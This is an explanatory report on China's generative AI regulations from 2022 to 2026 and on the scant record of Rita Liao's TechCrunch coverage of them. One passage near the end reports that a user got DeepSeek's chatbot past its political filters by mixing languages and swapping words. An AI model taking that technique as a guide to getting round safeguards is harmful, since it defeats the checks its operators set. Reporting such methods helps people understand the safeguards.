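# Rita Liao's TechCrunch coverage of China's generative AI rules, 2022 to 2023

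## Rita Liao's reporting and the rules already in place

Rita Liao covered Asia for TechCrunch, an American technology news site, while China wrote its first rules for generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published the Draft Measures on 11 April 2023. The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August. By then China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. Schildkraut and Zhang (2023) remarked in *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations*, a lawyers' overview from April 2023, that the Western press had paid less attention to China's steady rulemaking than to the proposals in Brussels and Washington.

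### Liao's beat and the limits of the record

There is little independent information about Liao's career. When she was about to move to a part-time role in March 2024, Roush (2024) briefly described her background in *Liao moving to part-time role at TechCrunch*, written for a site that covers business journalism. She was especially interested in Chinese companies expanding abroad and in "web3" projects (services built on blockchains) with real-world uses. Before TechCrunch, she wrote for Tech in Asia and TechNode, two English-language outlets that cover the region's technology companies. Before that, she managed communications for the Asian start-up accelerators run by SOSV, an investment firm. She studied political science and visual arts at Bowdoin College in Maine.

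Roush's notice does not mention AI regulation. A few searches for Liao's name also found no independent page crediting her with an article on the 2023 rules. This is weak evidence that she did not cover them, because the searches left out footnotes and newsletters, where a short news story often gets its only outside credit. A reporter on the Asia beat could easily have written about the rules without being named outside TechCrunch. Her interest in Chinese companies going abroad is related to the subject but does not show that she wrote about the rules. An account of her coverage based on outside sources, without her TechCrunch articles, is second-hand and incomplete. It can credit her only with work that an independent source attributes to her, and where such a source cites TechCrunch without a byline, it can credit only TechCrunch.

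Even if her byline were confirmed, it would be weak evidence of what she thought of the rules. News reports describe what happened, analysis explains what it probably means, and opinion pieces argue that it is good or bad. One article can mix these. In the week China's rules on synthetic media took effect, Fortune (2023) reported that they banned deepfakes deemed harmful to national security or the economy, which is news. The same article predicted that China would serve as a case study for legislators elsewhere, which is analysis. Neither statement expresses approval. Similarly, a reporter who writes that Chinese chatbots must uphold "core socialist values", the official list of values that the Chinese state promotes, has described a requirement without endorsing it or objecting to it.

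### The regulator

Specialists disagree about what kind of institution the CAC is. *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, traces it to May 2011, when the State Council (China's cabinet) set up an internet information office inside the propaganda system to manage online content and punish websites that broke the rules. In 2014 the office also became the staff of a Communist Party cybersecurity group chaired by Xi Jinping, and it acquired its present English name, though its Chinese name stayed the same. Since 2018 the official description has been "a single institution with two nameplates", one for the state and one for the party, and the party lists it among the bodies directly under its Central Committee. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the party's propaganda department.

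The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) originally regulated online content, and three laws later widened its remit. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 gave it a coordinating role over network security, and two laws of 2021 added powers over data security and personal information. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the CAC also directly controls several technical bodies, including the national domain-name registry and the committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

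In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of it and suspended new user registrations. Soon afterward, it ordered Chinese app stores to remove DiDi's apps. A year later it fined the company $1.2 billion. DigiChina points out that the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not study the reasoning.

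### Laws and departmental rules

China's rules on AI are departmental rules, which rank two levels below laws, although news stories often call every binding Chinese text a "law". China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the official English text of the statute on lawmaking, describes the two higher levels. The national legislature or its Standing Committee passes a law, and the president signs the order that promulgates it. The State Council makes administrative regulations, which the premier signs. A ministry or agency issues departmental rules itself, within its own field, and they bind companies nationwide without a vote in the legislature.

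Until recently, it was unclear whether the CAC had the authority to issue departmental rules. According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), the older text of the Legislation Law gave that power to cabinet-level departments and to regulatory agencies directly under the State Council. The CAC has called its rules departmental rules since 2017. But the State Council's 2018 list of its component bodies placed the CAC with the party, and the personal information law refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual phrase about departmental rules. DigiChina took this as a sign that the CAC's texts might belong to another category, possibly one that does not exist yet.

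The legislature amended the Legislation Law on 13 March 2023, four weeks before the Draft Measures appeared. The amended law also lets other bodies "prescribed by national law" issue departmental rules. NPC Observer gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, another party body with a limited identity as a state agency. The CAC looks like a similar case, since national laws name it and give it duties, but that doesn't settle how far those laws let it make rules about AI.

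The doubt about the CAC's rulemaking power made little practical difference to companies. The CAC issued the draft rules on algorithms and synthetic media by itself, but ministries with undisputed rulemaking power co-signed the final versions. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) lists the synthetic media rules as departmental rules without comment. The rules' lower legal rank does limit the penalties. Where no higher law applies, the heaviest fine in the algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan, around $15,000, while the CAC based DiDi's $1.2 billion fine on the three laws.

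### The rules on recommendation algorithms

A recommendation algorithm selects and orders what a user sees, such as stories in a news feed, videos in an app or products in search results. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that China began regulating AI with these algorithms because of a news app. Toutiao, made by ByteDance, had become the country's most popular news app by 2016. That December its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app only matched people with what interested them and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for promoting a story, but Toutiao left that choice to software.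 In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

The rules came to address other concerns besides the first. A 2020 magazine article described how delivery apps set routes and times that put couriers in danger, and after a public outcry a clause on workers was added to the draft. This is why the final text, signed on 31 December 2021 and in force from 1 March 2022, reads like several regulations in one. *Translation* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) provides the text in English. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations", have people intervene manually in prominent places such as front pages and lists of hot searches, and not generate fake news. Users gain the right to switch off recommendations, to delete the tags an app has attached to them, and to receive an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Companies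 may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and they must respect the pay and rest of workers whose shifts an algorithm assigns.

The two procedures in this text that matter most for what came later apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could sway what people think or bring them together to act. The phrase can be read broadly, and early registrations ranged from search filters to apps with parenting tips.

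Algorithm filing is the first procedure. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider enters its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report in a national registry. The regulator then has 30 working days to check that the papers are complete and, if they are, must issue a filing number, which the company displays on its site or app. Formally, this is a record rather than a licence, since the service is already running. Sheehan found, however, that the CAC collects much more than it publishes. Under its user manual, companies are asked to list the datasets behind an algorithm and state whether they contain biometric or identity data, while the public gets a short, non-technical description. He also reports that in 2023 officials began to withhold acceptance until a generative model satisfied them, which made the registry much closer to a permit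 system.

The other procedure, the security assessment, reviews the risks a service poses to security and public order. A single sentence in the algorithm rules requires one and leaves the method to other state regulations. The rules also let officials run their own assessments and set deadlines for fixing problems.

The definition of algorithmic recommendation includes "generative or synthetic-type" algorithms, alongside ranking and search. So almost a year before ChatGPT, rules on news feeds already covered some content-generating software.

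### The deep synthesis rules

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using AI to create or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. It covers most of what people now call generative AI. Officials first focused more narrowly on deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, after a video that swapped one actress's face for another's spread across the Chinese internet in February 2019. In a May 2020 report, the research arm of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, called "deepfake" an unscientific label and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted both the term and the report's broad view of the technology. That broad view may have brought more products under the rules than Tencent wanted, though Sheehan adds that officials may have planned a wide scope anyway.

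The CAC and two ministries signed the rules on 25 November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), an English copy in an archive of AI policy documents, shows how closely the rules fit a chatbot, although nobody had one like ChatGPT in mind. Their list of technologies includes "question-and-answer dialogues". A provider must check each user's real identity, for instance by mobile number or identity card, and may not offer publishing functions to anyone it has not checked. It must review users' input and the system's output, by machine or by hand, keep logs, and report illegal material. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must also act to correct it.

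The rules require two kinds of labels. All generated or edited content must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with use. Content that might mislead the public also needs a visible label, and the first examples listed are smart dialogue and writing services that imitate a person. Nobody may remove either kind of label. Providers of tools that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned.

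The filing and security assessment duties carry over from the algorithm rules, but they now also apply to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology for someone else's service. A firm that rents out a language model cannot leave the paperwork to the developer of an app built on it. For tools that generate or edit faces and voices, or other material that might affect national security or the nation's image, both the provider and the supplier must carry out an assessment or hire a professional body to do it.

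Article 13 requires app stores to check a deep synthesis service's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove the service if it breaks the rules. When the CAC acted through the stores against Toutiao in 2018 and DiDi in 2021, it issued an order about each company. Article 13 instead makes checking a routine duty for the stores, which is relevant background to Apple's removal of apps in the summer of 2023.

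### Early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the deep synthesis rules were signed. The rules technically covered it, but their drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular such a system would be. According to Sheehan, the regulators soon decided they needed new rules.

Chinese companies moved at least as fast. By 8 February, The China Project's *Baidu launches Ernie Bot amid ChatGPT hype* described online discussion in China ranging from excitement about chatbots to worry that the country could not keep pace. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, had announced a ChatGPT rival called Ernie Bot, and its shares rose almost 15% on the news. Two weeks later, BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that more than 400 companies had signed up as early users before the product's release. Dozens of other firms, including the online retailers Alibaba and JD.com, had said they would build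 similar tools. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that moving first gave his company an advantage.

Baidu's unveiling of its bot on 16 March went badly, and Fortune (2023) wrote of a "rocky start", though analysts stayed hopeful about the longer term. Baidu had opened the bot only to invited testers. Any company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public already faced identity checks, content review, labels, filing and, in many cases, a security assessment. The CAC published the Draft Measures 26 days after Baidu's event, with comments due by 10 May.

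## What the April 2023 draft required and what the final rules changed

The Draft Measures had 21 short articles, and some of their demands looked impossible to meet. According to Sun and Zeng, two legal researchers who compared the draft with the final rules in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, the CAC approved a revised text internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. The CAC and six other bodies, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science, industry and education, published the revision on 13 July as the Interim Measures. It has 24 articles. It keeps most of the draft's duties, many in a weaker form, and adds articles that promise support for the industry.

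### Who the rules cover

Article 2 of the draft covered "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" as well as services for the public, in the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. On that reading, a university laboratory would have to meet the same standards as a company offering a commercial chatbot. Helen Toner, one of the translators, found this puzzling because the remaining articles addressed only providers of products and services. Her comments appear in DigiChina's April 2023 collection of expert reactions, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*

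The puzzle may come from the translation. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that, in the Chinese, the rules apply only to those who develop or use the technology and also serve the public with it. The original wording supports this reading. If they are right, the draft never covered pure research, and later accounts that the final rules were drastically narrower overstate the change.

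The draft was unclear about who counted as "the public". Sun and Zeng asked whether it would cover a service licensed to one company for in-house use. Article 2 of the Interim Measures resolved this by exempting companies, research institutions and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. According to *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, this eased the worries of many businesses that wanted such tools to make their own staff more efficient.

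The final text also added Article 20, which covers services provided from outside mainland China. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice probably means blocking it. Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, notes that the text does not expressly forbid people in China to use foreign services.

### Core socialist values and responsibility for content

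Article 4 of the draft required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values". It prohibited a long list of material, including subversion of state power, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information and anything that might "upset economic order or social order". The final Article 4, in the translation reproduced as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires providers and users to "uphold" the values. It drops the phrase about upsetting order and refers instead to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. That should make the list narrower, although it adds harming "the nation's image".

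The final rules also added users to the clause. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, point out that Article 4 attaches no direct legal liability to users, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce their obligations.

Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations told DigiChina that the values clause did not depart from China's existing content rules. But complying with it was a new kind of problem. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at a Washington think tank, explained in the same collection that keyword filtering does not work on a system that composes a new answer to each question. Companies would have to control the training data and steer the model, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes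 it toward the ones they prefer. Triolo warned that heavy guardrails could make the answers predictable and dull.

Both the draft and the final Interim Measures make the provider responsible for what its system generates. The draft called the provider "the producer of the content", a new term without a legal definition. Article 9 of the Interim Measures uses "producers of online information content", a category from the CAC's earlier rules on online content. Zou and Zhang describe the Measures as the first Chinese regulation to treat AI service providers as content producers. Chinese law ordinarily holds a platform liable for a user's post only if it knew or should have known about the infringement. A chatbot provider is directly responsible for the chatbot's output and must also act against illegal material it discovers. Some Chinese scholars consider these combined duties too heavy. Zou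 and Zhang defend them, arguing that a provider's training choices shape every answer.

The responsibility extends to companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface. Toner called the draft rule "appealingly simple" but expected trouble, since it would make the original developer liable for its customers' choices about their own apps. The final definition of a provider still includes such companies.

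### Accuracy and training data

The draft required all generated content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no inherent understanding of what is true. Article 4 of the final rules calls for providers to take "effective measures", based on the type of service they offer, to make their output more accurate and reliable.

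Article 7 changed in a similar way. The draft required providers to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", while the final text requires them to take effective measures to raise the quality of training data and improve it on those four counts. If a company trained a model on millions of carefully filtered web pages but missed a false claim, it would have failed to ensure accuracy under the draft, whereas under the Interim Measures regulators would have to decide whether its filtering was good enough. Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, describes this as a shift toward a negligence standard, which judges the care a company took, in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

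The change was valuable to Chinese developers because they needed large amounts of data. Toner had predicted that the draft's vague, demanding wording would make it hard for them to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors.

The final rules kept other duties about data. Article 7 still requires providers to use data with "lawful sources", and it extends the requirement to foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The regulators did remove the draft's sentence that made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2023) reports. The requirement on foundation models could be awkward for a small company that builds on an open-source model, since many such models come without a full account of their training data. Providers must also still respect intellectual property and have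 consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Neither the draft nor the final rules explain when training on copyrighted work counts as infringement.

### Identity checks, retraining and penalties

Article 9 of the draft required providers to collect users' real identities, in line with the Cybersecurity Law. The Interim Measures dropped that clause and instead require a service agreement with each registered user. The change probably made little practical difference. Davis Wright Tremaine cautions that the Cybersecurity Law may still require identity checks, and the deep synthesis rules, already in force, separately required them.

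The draft also required a provider whose chatbot produced forbidden content to filter that content and, within three months, retrain the model or take similar steps to stop it from recurring. Article 14 of the final text drops the deadline. Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the problem through measures such as retraining, and report it to the authorities, which the draft did not require. Angela Huyue Zhang considers the removal of the deadline a major relief, given the cost of training large models. In an analysis of the draft for the Carnegie Endowment, *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, however, O'Shaughnessy (2023) had taken the three months as a sign of flexibility because they gave companies time to repair a fault.

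The draft proposed small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for providers that refused to correct a violation or committed a grave one, but only where no higher law set a penalty. The Interim Measures dropped these fines. Where no higher law sets a penalty, regulators can instead issue warnings, criticise a company publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Penalties under the cybersecurity, data and personal information laws still apply and can be far heavier, as they were for DiDi.

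Several less prominent changes affected users, and most of them reduced what providers owed them:

| Matter | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Article 11 bans profiling users from their input and usage | No ban on profiling; Article 11 forbids collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Overreliance and addiction | Article 10 covers all users | Article 10 covers minors |
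| Misuse by users | Article 19 requires providers to suspend or end service, even for breaches of business ethics | Article 14 covers illegal activity; providers can start with a warning, but must keep records and report it |
| Details of data and algorithms | Article 17 requires information that could affect users' trust or choices, as regulators direct | Article 19 requires explanations to inspectors, who must keep secrets confidential |
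| Labels on images and video | Article 16 applies the deep synthesis rules | Article 12 does the same |

### Security assessment and algorithm filing

The draft required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before offering a generative AI product to the public. In effect, this treated any such product as able to influence public opinion. Sun and Zeng reported in June 2023 that seven Chinese scholars had proposed limiting the assessment to services that could actually do so.

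Article 17 of the Interim Measures adopts that limit. Both duties now apply only to services that could sway or mobilise the public, the test already used in the algorithm rules. Other services can launch without meeting either duty, which Angela Huyue Zhang thinks particularly helps small start-ups. How much it helps depends on how officials apply the test, and the Interim Measures don't explain how they should. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 64 generative AI services on its register in December 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

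A start-up whose chatbot app is open to anyone in mainland China falls under Article 2 because the chatbot generates text for the public. Article 22 counts anyone who uses the technology to provide such a service as a provider, whether they trained the model or rent it. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot that discusses news, history and politics with anyone almost certainly could, so the start-up needs both.

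In practice, there is more paperwork than Article 17 suggests. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" system in which providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and make a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a local registration instead of the generative AI filing. The CAC had 955 of these registrations by the end of October 2026. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

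If a start-up offered only a knitting-pattern generator, it could argue that Article 17 did not apply. It would still have to follow the rules on content, training data, labels and complaints, because Article 2 would cover it.

An insurance company whose employees use a language model to summarise claims, for example, is exempt from the Interim Measures, including Article 17, because Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public. The company still has to protect the personal information in its claims, and Sun and Zeng note that the algorithm and deep synthesis rules have no similar limit. If the company later puts the tool on its website for customers, the Measures apply, and it has to consider whether Article 17 requires an assessment. The case for avoiding the assessment would be stronger for an assistant that answers only questions about insurance policies than for the general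 chatbot.

The rules are less clear about companies that supply models to other businesses. An expert opinion published on the CAC's WeChat account supported both internal use and this kind of supply between organisations. But the opinion does not have the force of a rule, and the definition of a provider includes companies that offer generative AI through programming interfaces.

### The dispute over what the changes meant

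The news site Quartz reported in July 2023 that China appeared to have "softened" its proposals. It correctly noted that the fines were gone and the duty on data quality was weaker, but it described the new exemption as covering only technology developed for use outside China. Article 2 also exempts a company that works entirely inside China, provided it doesn't serve the public. Quartz listed the security assessment among the rules that had stayed, but didn't mention that it now applied more narrowly. Limited searches so far have found no independent report of what Rita Liao wrote about either the draft or the final rules.

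There is good evidence that Beijing was accommodating industry. Articles 3, 5 and 6 of the Interim Measures, which the draft largely lacked, promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation, encourage new applications and support shared computing power and training data. Article 1 cites the law on scientific and technological progress as part of the rules' legal basis. Sun and Zeng think that feedback from legal experts, state research institutes and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime influenced the revisions. Xinhua, the official news agency, also emphasized support for industry in *China moves to support generative AI, regulate applications* (2023), which mentioned measures to boost the technology before the requirements for providers. Zou and Zhang quote the legal scholar Liming Wang, who saw falling behind technologically as the greatest danger to China.

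O'Shaughnessy had used the draft to argue that vague rules give regulators leverage. The draft, at about 2,300 Chinese characters, was too short to define "false information" or harm to mental health. No developer could guarantee that a model would never produce forbidden content, so enforcing the text literally would have come close to banning the technology. Officials would have to choose when to enforce it, and companies would have reason to do as they were told. Caroline Meinhardt made a similar point about privacy in the DigiChina collection, calling the draft "a powerful lever" for shutting services down.

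The revisions weaken O'Shaughnessy's argument, but it still holds for political content, where the state cares most about control. A company can take effective measures to improve accuracy, even though it could never guarantee the truth. But the Interim Measures do not explain which measures count as effective or what upholding core socialist values involves, and regulators can still suspend a service. Zou and Zhang also find many of the final provisions too general to apply without further standards.

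This is compatible with the view that Beijing was helping the industry. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* interprets the changes as encouraging innovation while letting the party keep control over information. Angela Huyue Zhang likewise describes strict information control and friendly treatment of business. She also argues that the rules do little to protect the Chinese public and work mainly as a signal to investors, companies and officials.

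Zhang reasons that Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion and look to the leadership for guidance on how to use it. They can see which way policy is moving from the changes between a draft and a final text. Such changes are also more credible than a speech, because several ministries with different interests had to agree on them. Investors needed reassurance in 2023 because a crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value and youth unemployment had passed 20 percent. The negotiations between the ministries were not public, so Zhang infers from the text and its timing that officials who favoured AI development had gained the upper hand over those who wanted tight controls.

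The claim that the final rules protect users weakly is easier to check. Zhang observes that the Interim Measures mostly repeat existing law, and a comparison with the draft supports her. O'Shaughnessy criticized the draft's political purpose but said its profiling ban and transparency duties could protect millions of people from harm if regulators enforced them evenly. The final rules have no profiling ban, and they require providers to explain their training data in detail to inspectors. Users did gain an easy way to complain and published time limits for a reply, both required by Article 15. But Zou and Zhang point out that the rules give users no specific way to appeal if a provider cuts them off for supposedly illegal activity.

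Zhang acknowledged that "interim" rules are a weak commitment. The rules were still in force in mid-2026, when China had no general AI law, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. By then the CAC was putting more effort into enforcement. In April 2026 it began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, whose targets included companies that had not completed the required filings.

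## How Apple, the large platforms and startups responded

On 12 July 2023, the day before the CAC published the Interim Measures, Reuters counted almost 80 Chinese AI models but no Chinese chatbot that the general public could use (Ye, 2023). Baidu's Ernie Bot and SenseTime's SenseChat were still open only to selected testers. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had said in May that the company was waiting for government approval. Jialong Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, blamed the lack of a formal framework, without which many companies could not test their products on large numbers of people.

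Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Ye that China's "pre-emptive" rules stifled innovation and slowed its companies as they tried to catch up. Investors had still put almost $14 billion into start-ups in six months. Huawei said its Pangu model would mostly serve businesses, in jobs such as inspecting freight trains and predicting the weather. Baidu said that more than 150,000 companies had applied to test Ernie Bot and that over 300 were trying it in areas like customer service and marketing. The final rules favoured this focus on business customers, since they exempted tools that a company uses only internally.

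Ordinary people in China could also reach a chatbot through Apple's Chinese App Store, which sold many small chatbot apps. A good number of these apps seem to have relied on ChatGPT.

### The App Store removals

Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-like apps in China on 1 August 2023. Shen took the figure in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* from Qimai, a Chinese platform that tracks app stores. The removed apps included ChatGAi Plus, a chatbot and translation service that had ranked ninth among paid apps until that afternoon, and OpenCat, which gave users access to ChatGPT. Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot app that the Chinese company iFlytek had launched with some fanfare on 29 June.

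Zhenlu Zuo, a developer of OpenCat, posted a screenshot of Apple's notice on X. AppleMagazine's *Generative AI Apps Purged from China App Store* says TechCrunch also quoted the notice. It reprinted the passage without naming a TechCrunch reporter, so the credit goes to TechCrunch rather than Liao, although the story was within her beat. Apple wrote that the government had been tightening its rules on "deep synthesis technologies (DST) and generative AI services, including ChatGPT". Deep synthesis services needed permits, including a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). OpenCat was "associated with ChatGPT", which had no such permits.

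AppleMagazine attributed the removals to the Interim Measures, as did Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, but the Measures did not take effect until 15 August. That explanation also fits poorly with Apple's wording, which mentioned generative AI but tied the permits to deep synthesis. Shen reports that Apple urged developers to comply with the deep synthesis rules, in force since January. Those rules already required app stores to police such services, so Apple had a legal reason to act without the Interim Measures.

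But the deep synthesis rules had been in force for more than six months, and Apple had left the apps in the store, so something must have changed by August. The obvious explanation is that the new rules were about to take effect. Another possibility is that officials privately asked Apple to remove the apps, though none of the three reports cites such a request. Apple did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions. Most likely, the deep synthesis rules were the stated legal ground for the removal, and the new rules explain its timing.

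The MIIT licence is harder to explain, because filings under the deep synthesis rules go to the CAC. The licence was probably a separate requirement, but the quoted part of Apple's notice does not identify it.

Gizmodo also quoted Yaqiu Wang of Human Rights Watch, who thought regulators could probably already punish AI companies for subversive content and the new rules only made this simpler. Michael Caster of Article 19, a free-speech organisation, feared the rules could limit access to information by stopping people from using chatbots to translate foreign articles or learn how to use a VPN, a tool for getting around internet blocks.

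Spark was back in the store on Wednesday morning. iFlytek told investors that the app had been updated, but Shen does not report what changed. Spark's presence in the store since June seems to conflict with Ye's statement that no Chinese chatbot was open to the public, unless iFlytek was still limiting who could use it.

iFlytek had a language model of its own, so it could fix whatever was wrong. OpenCat's developers could not, because the missing permits were for ChatGPT, which belonged to OpenAI. They could replace ChatGPT with a Chinese model or give up the Chinese store. In early August 2023 the first option was not much use either, since few if any Chinese models had permission to serve the public.

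### The first approvals

On 31 August, TechNode, one of Liao's former employers, reported that 11 Chinese technology companies had received permission to release their ChatGPT-like tools in full. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone the same day, five and a half months after an unveiling at which it had passed off a recorded demonstration as live and its shares had fallen 10%. The approvals came only 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so officials had almost certainly begun their reviews earlier. Li's remark in May about waiting for approval also suggests this.

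In November, Baidu began charging 59.90 yuan (about $8) a month for a stronger version of Ernie Bot, and by the end of December it had announced that the chatbot had passed 100 million users. Journalists who tried Ernie Bot found that it would not discuss Xi Jinping or the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and often suggested changing the subject.

Baidu had also helped make the rules easier to meet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Baidu and other large companies quietly lobbied for changes to the April draft. After the final rules came out, a standards committee associated with the CAC wrote detailed security requirements. These were still highly burdensome, in Singer and Sheehan's view, but they showed developers more clearly than the Interim Measures how to comply.

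### Tests on political questions

The best account of what companies with their own models went through comes from 2024. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* summarizes a Financial Times report based on interviews with several people familiar with the process. The CAC required companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to submit their models for testing. Officials asked each model a series of questions, many of them about Xi or other politically sensitive subjects, and also examined the training data and the company's safety procedures. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the tests had taken months and a lot of trial and error.

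Companies also had to compile a list of thousands of sensitive keywords and questions and update it every week. A model could refuse no more than 5% of the questions in the safety tests, so a company could not pass by blocking everything on the list. The model had to avoid the most sensitive subjects, such as Tiananmen, and give an acceptable answer to nearly everything else.

A cap on refusals makes sense for a government that wants chatbots to be useful as well as compliant. It also makes compliance much more expensive than running a cheap keyword filter, because a company that can't rely on refusals has to train the model to answer in an approved way or catch a bad answer before the user sees it. Some companies built systems that replaced problematic answers in real time, and ByteDance was reportedly a leader in this. A laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety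 compliance rate" of 66.4%, against 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By that measure, even one of the best-prepared Chinese products fell short about a third of the time, though The Decoder does not explain the scoring.

Users could get past the controls too. Peter Gostev, head of AI at the online card retailer Moonpig, got DeepSeek's public chatbot to discuss Tiananmen by mixing languages and swapping words. Otherwise, the service deleted messages on forbidden subjects.

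The Financial Times relied partly on unnamed insiders, but its general account matches that of Singer and Sheehan, who describe specialised CAC teams auditing how often models respond appropriately to politically sensitive queries.

### What compliance costs large and small developers

Large platforms have more compliance work in absolute terms. A company like Baidu has to document its training data, build and update the question lists, get its model through the tests and file it. But it can spread the cost over many users (Ernie Bot reportedly had 300 million by June 2024), and it has enough influence to ask for changes in the rules.

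A start-up that trains its own model faces the same tests with far fewer people. Some cities have tried to make this easier. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's internet regulator now gives companies one-on-one guidance. By February 2026, 216 large models had been filed in the city, more than anywhere else in the country. Beijing puts the average filing time at two months, though this may leave out the time companies spend preparing.

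Most small developers do not train a model. A developer in OpenCat's position could now connect the app to a Chinese model that is already on file, register the app locally and avoid the model tests. The developer would then depend on the supplier, whose filters and permitted answers come with the model.

The numbers suggest that this lighter route has become the more popular one:

| Date | Services filed, running total | Apps registered, running total |
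|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| March 2025 | 346 | |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first figure comes from Cui and the second from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), which names DeepSeek and Ernie Bot among them. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China published the latest totals on 20 November 2026. Companies filed 446 services and registered 330 apps during 2025, then filed 497 services and registered 520 apps in the first ten months of 2026.

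A growing register does not prove that the rules are easy to meet, because it leaves out companies that failed, gave up, never applied or ignored the rules. Many companies seem to have ignored them. Merits & Tree (2026), a Chinese law firm, reports in its AI monthly for July, *人工智能月刊*, that the first phase of the CAC's 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the two registers together. Some of these products may have broken other rules, such as those on content, so the figure isn't a count of unfiled products, but it shows how much of the market the CAC was trying to police after launch.

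### Effects on speech and on the industry

Ge Chen, a legal scholar at Durham University, argues that the rules censor speech before anyone speaks. Chen wrote the China chapter of *"That Violates My Policies"*, a study that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Ordinary internet censorship blocks a post at publication or removes it afterwards. The Interim Measures apply to a model's training data and design as well as its output, so developers have to leave out politically sensitive material from the start. The model then produces less on those subjects even when no filter blocks a response.

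The argument depends partly on how broadly officials interpret the rules. Chen thinks they read vague terms such as "public order" very broadly and that the courts don't restrain them, because no Chinese judgment has ever weighed the constitutional right to free speech against other interests. The tests on political questions support Chen's account, since officials examined training data as well as answers. DeepSeek's deleted messages show that companies also use the older method of removing text after the model has written it.

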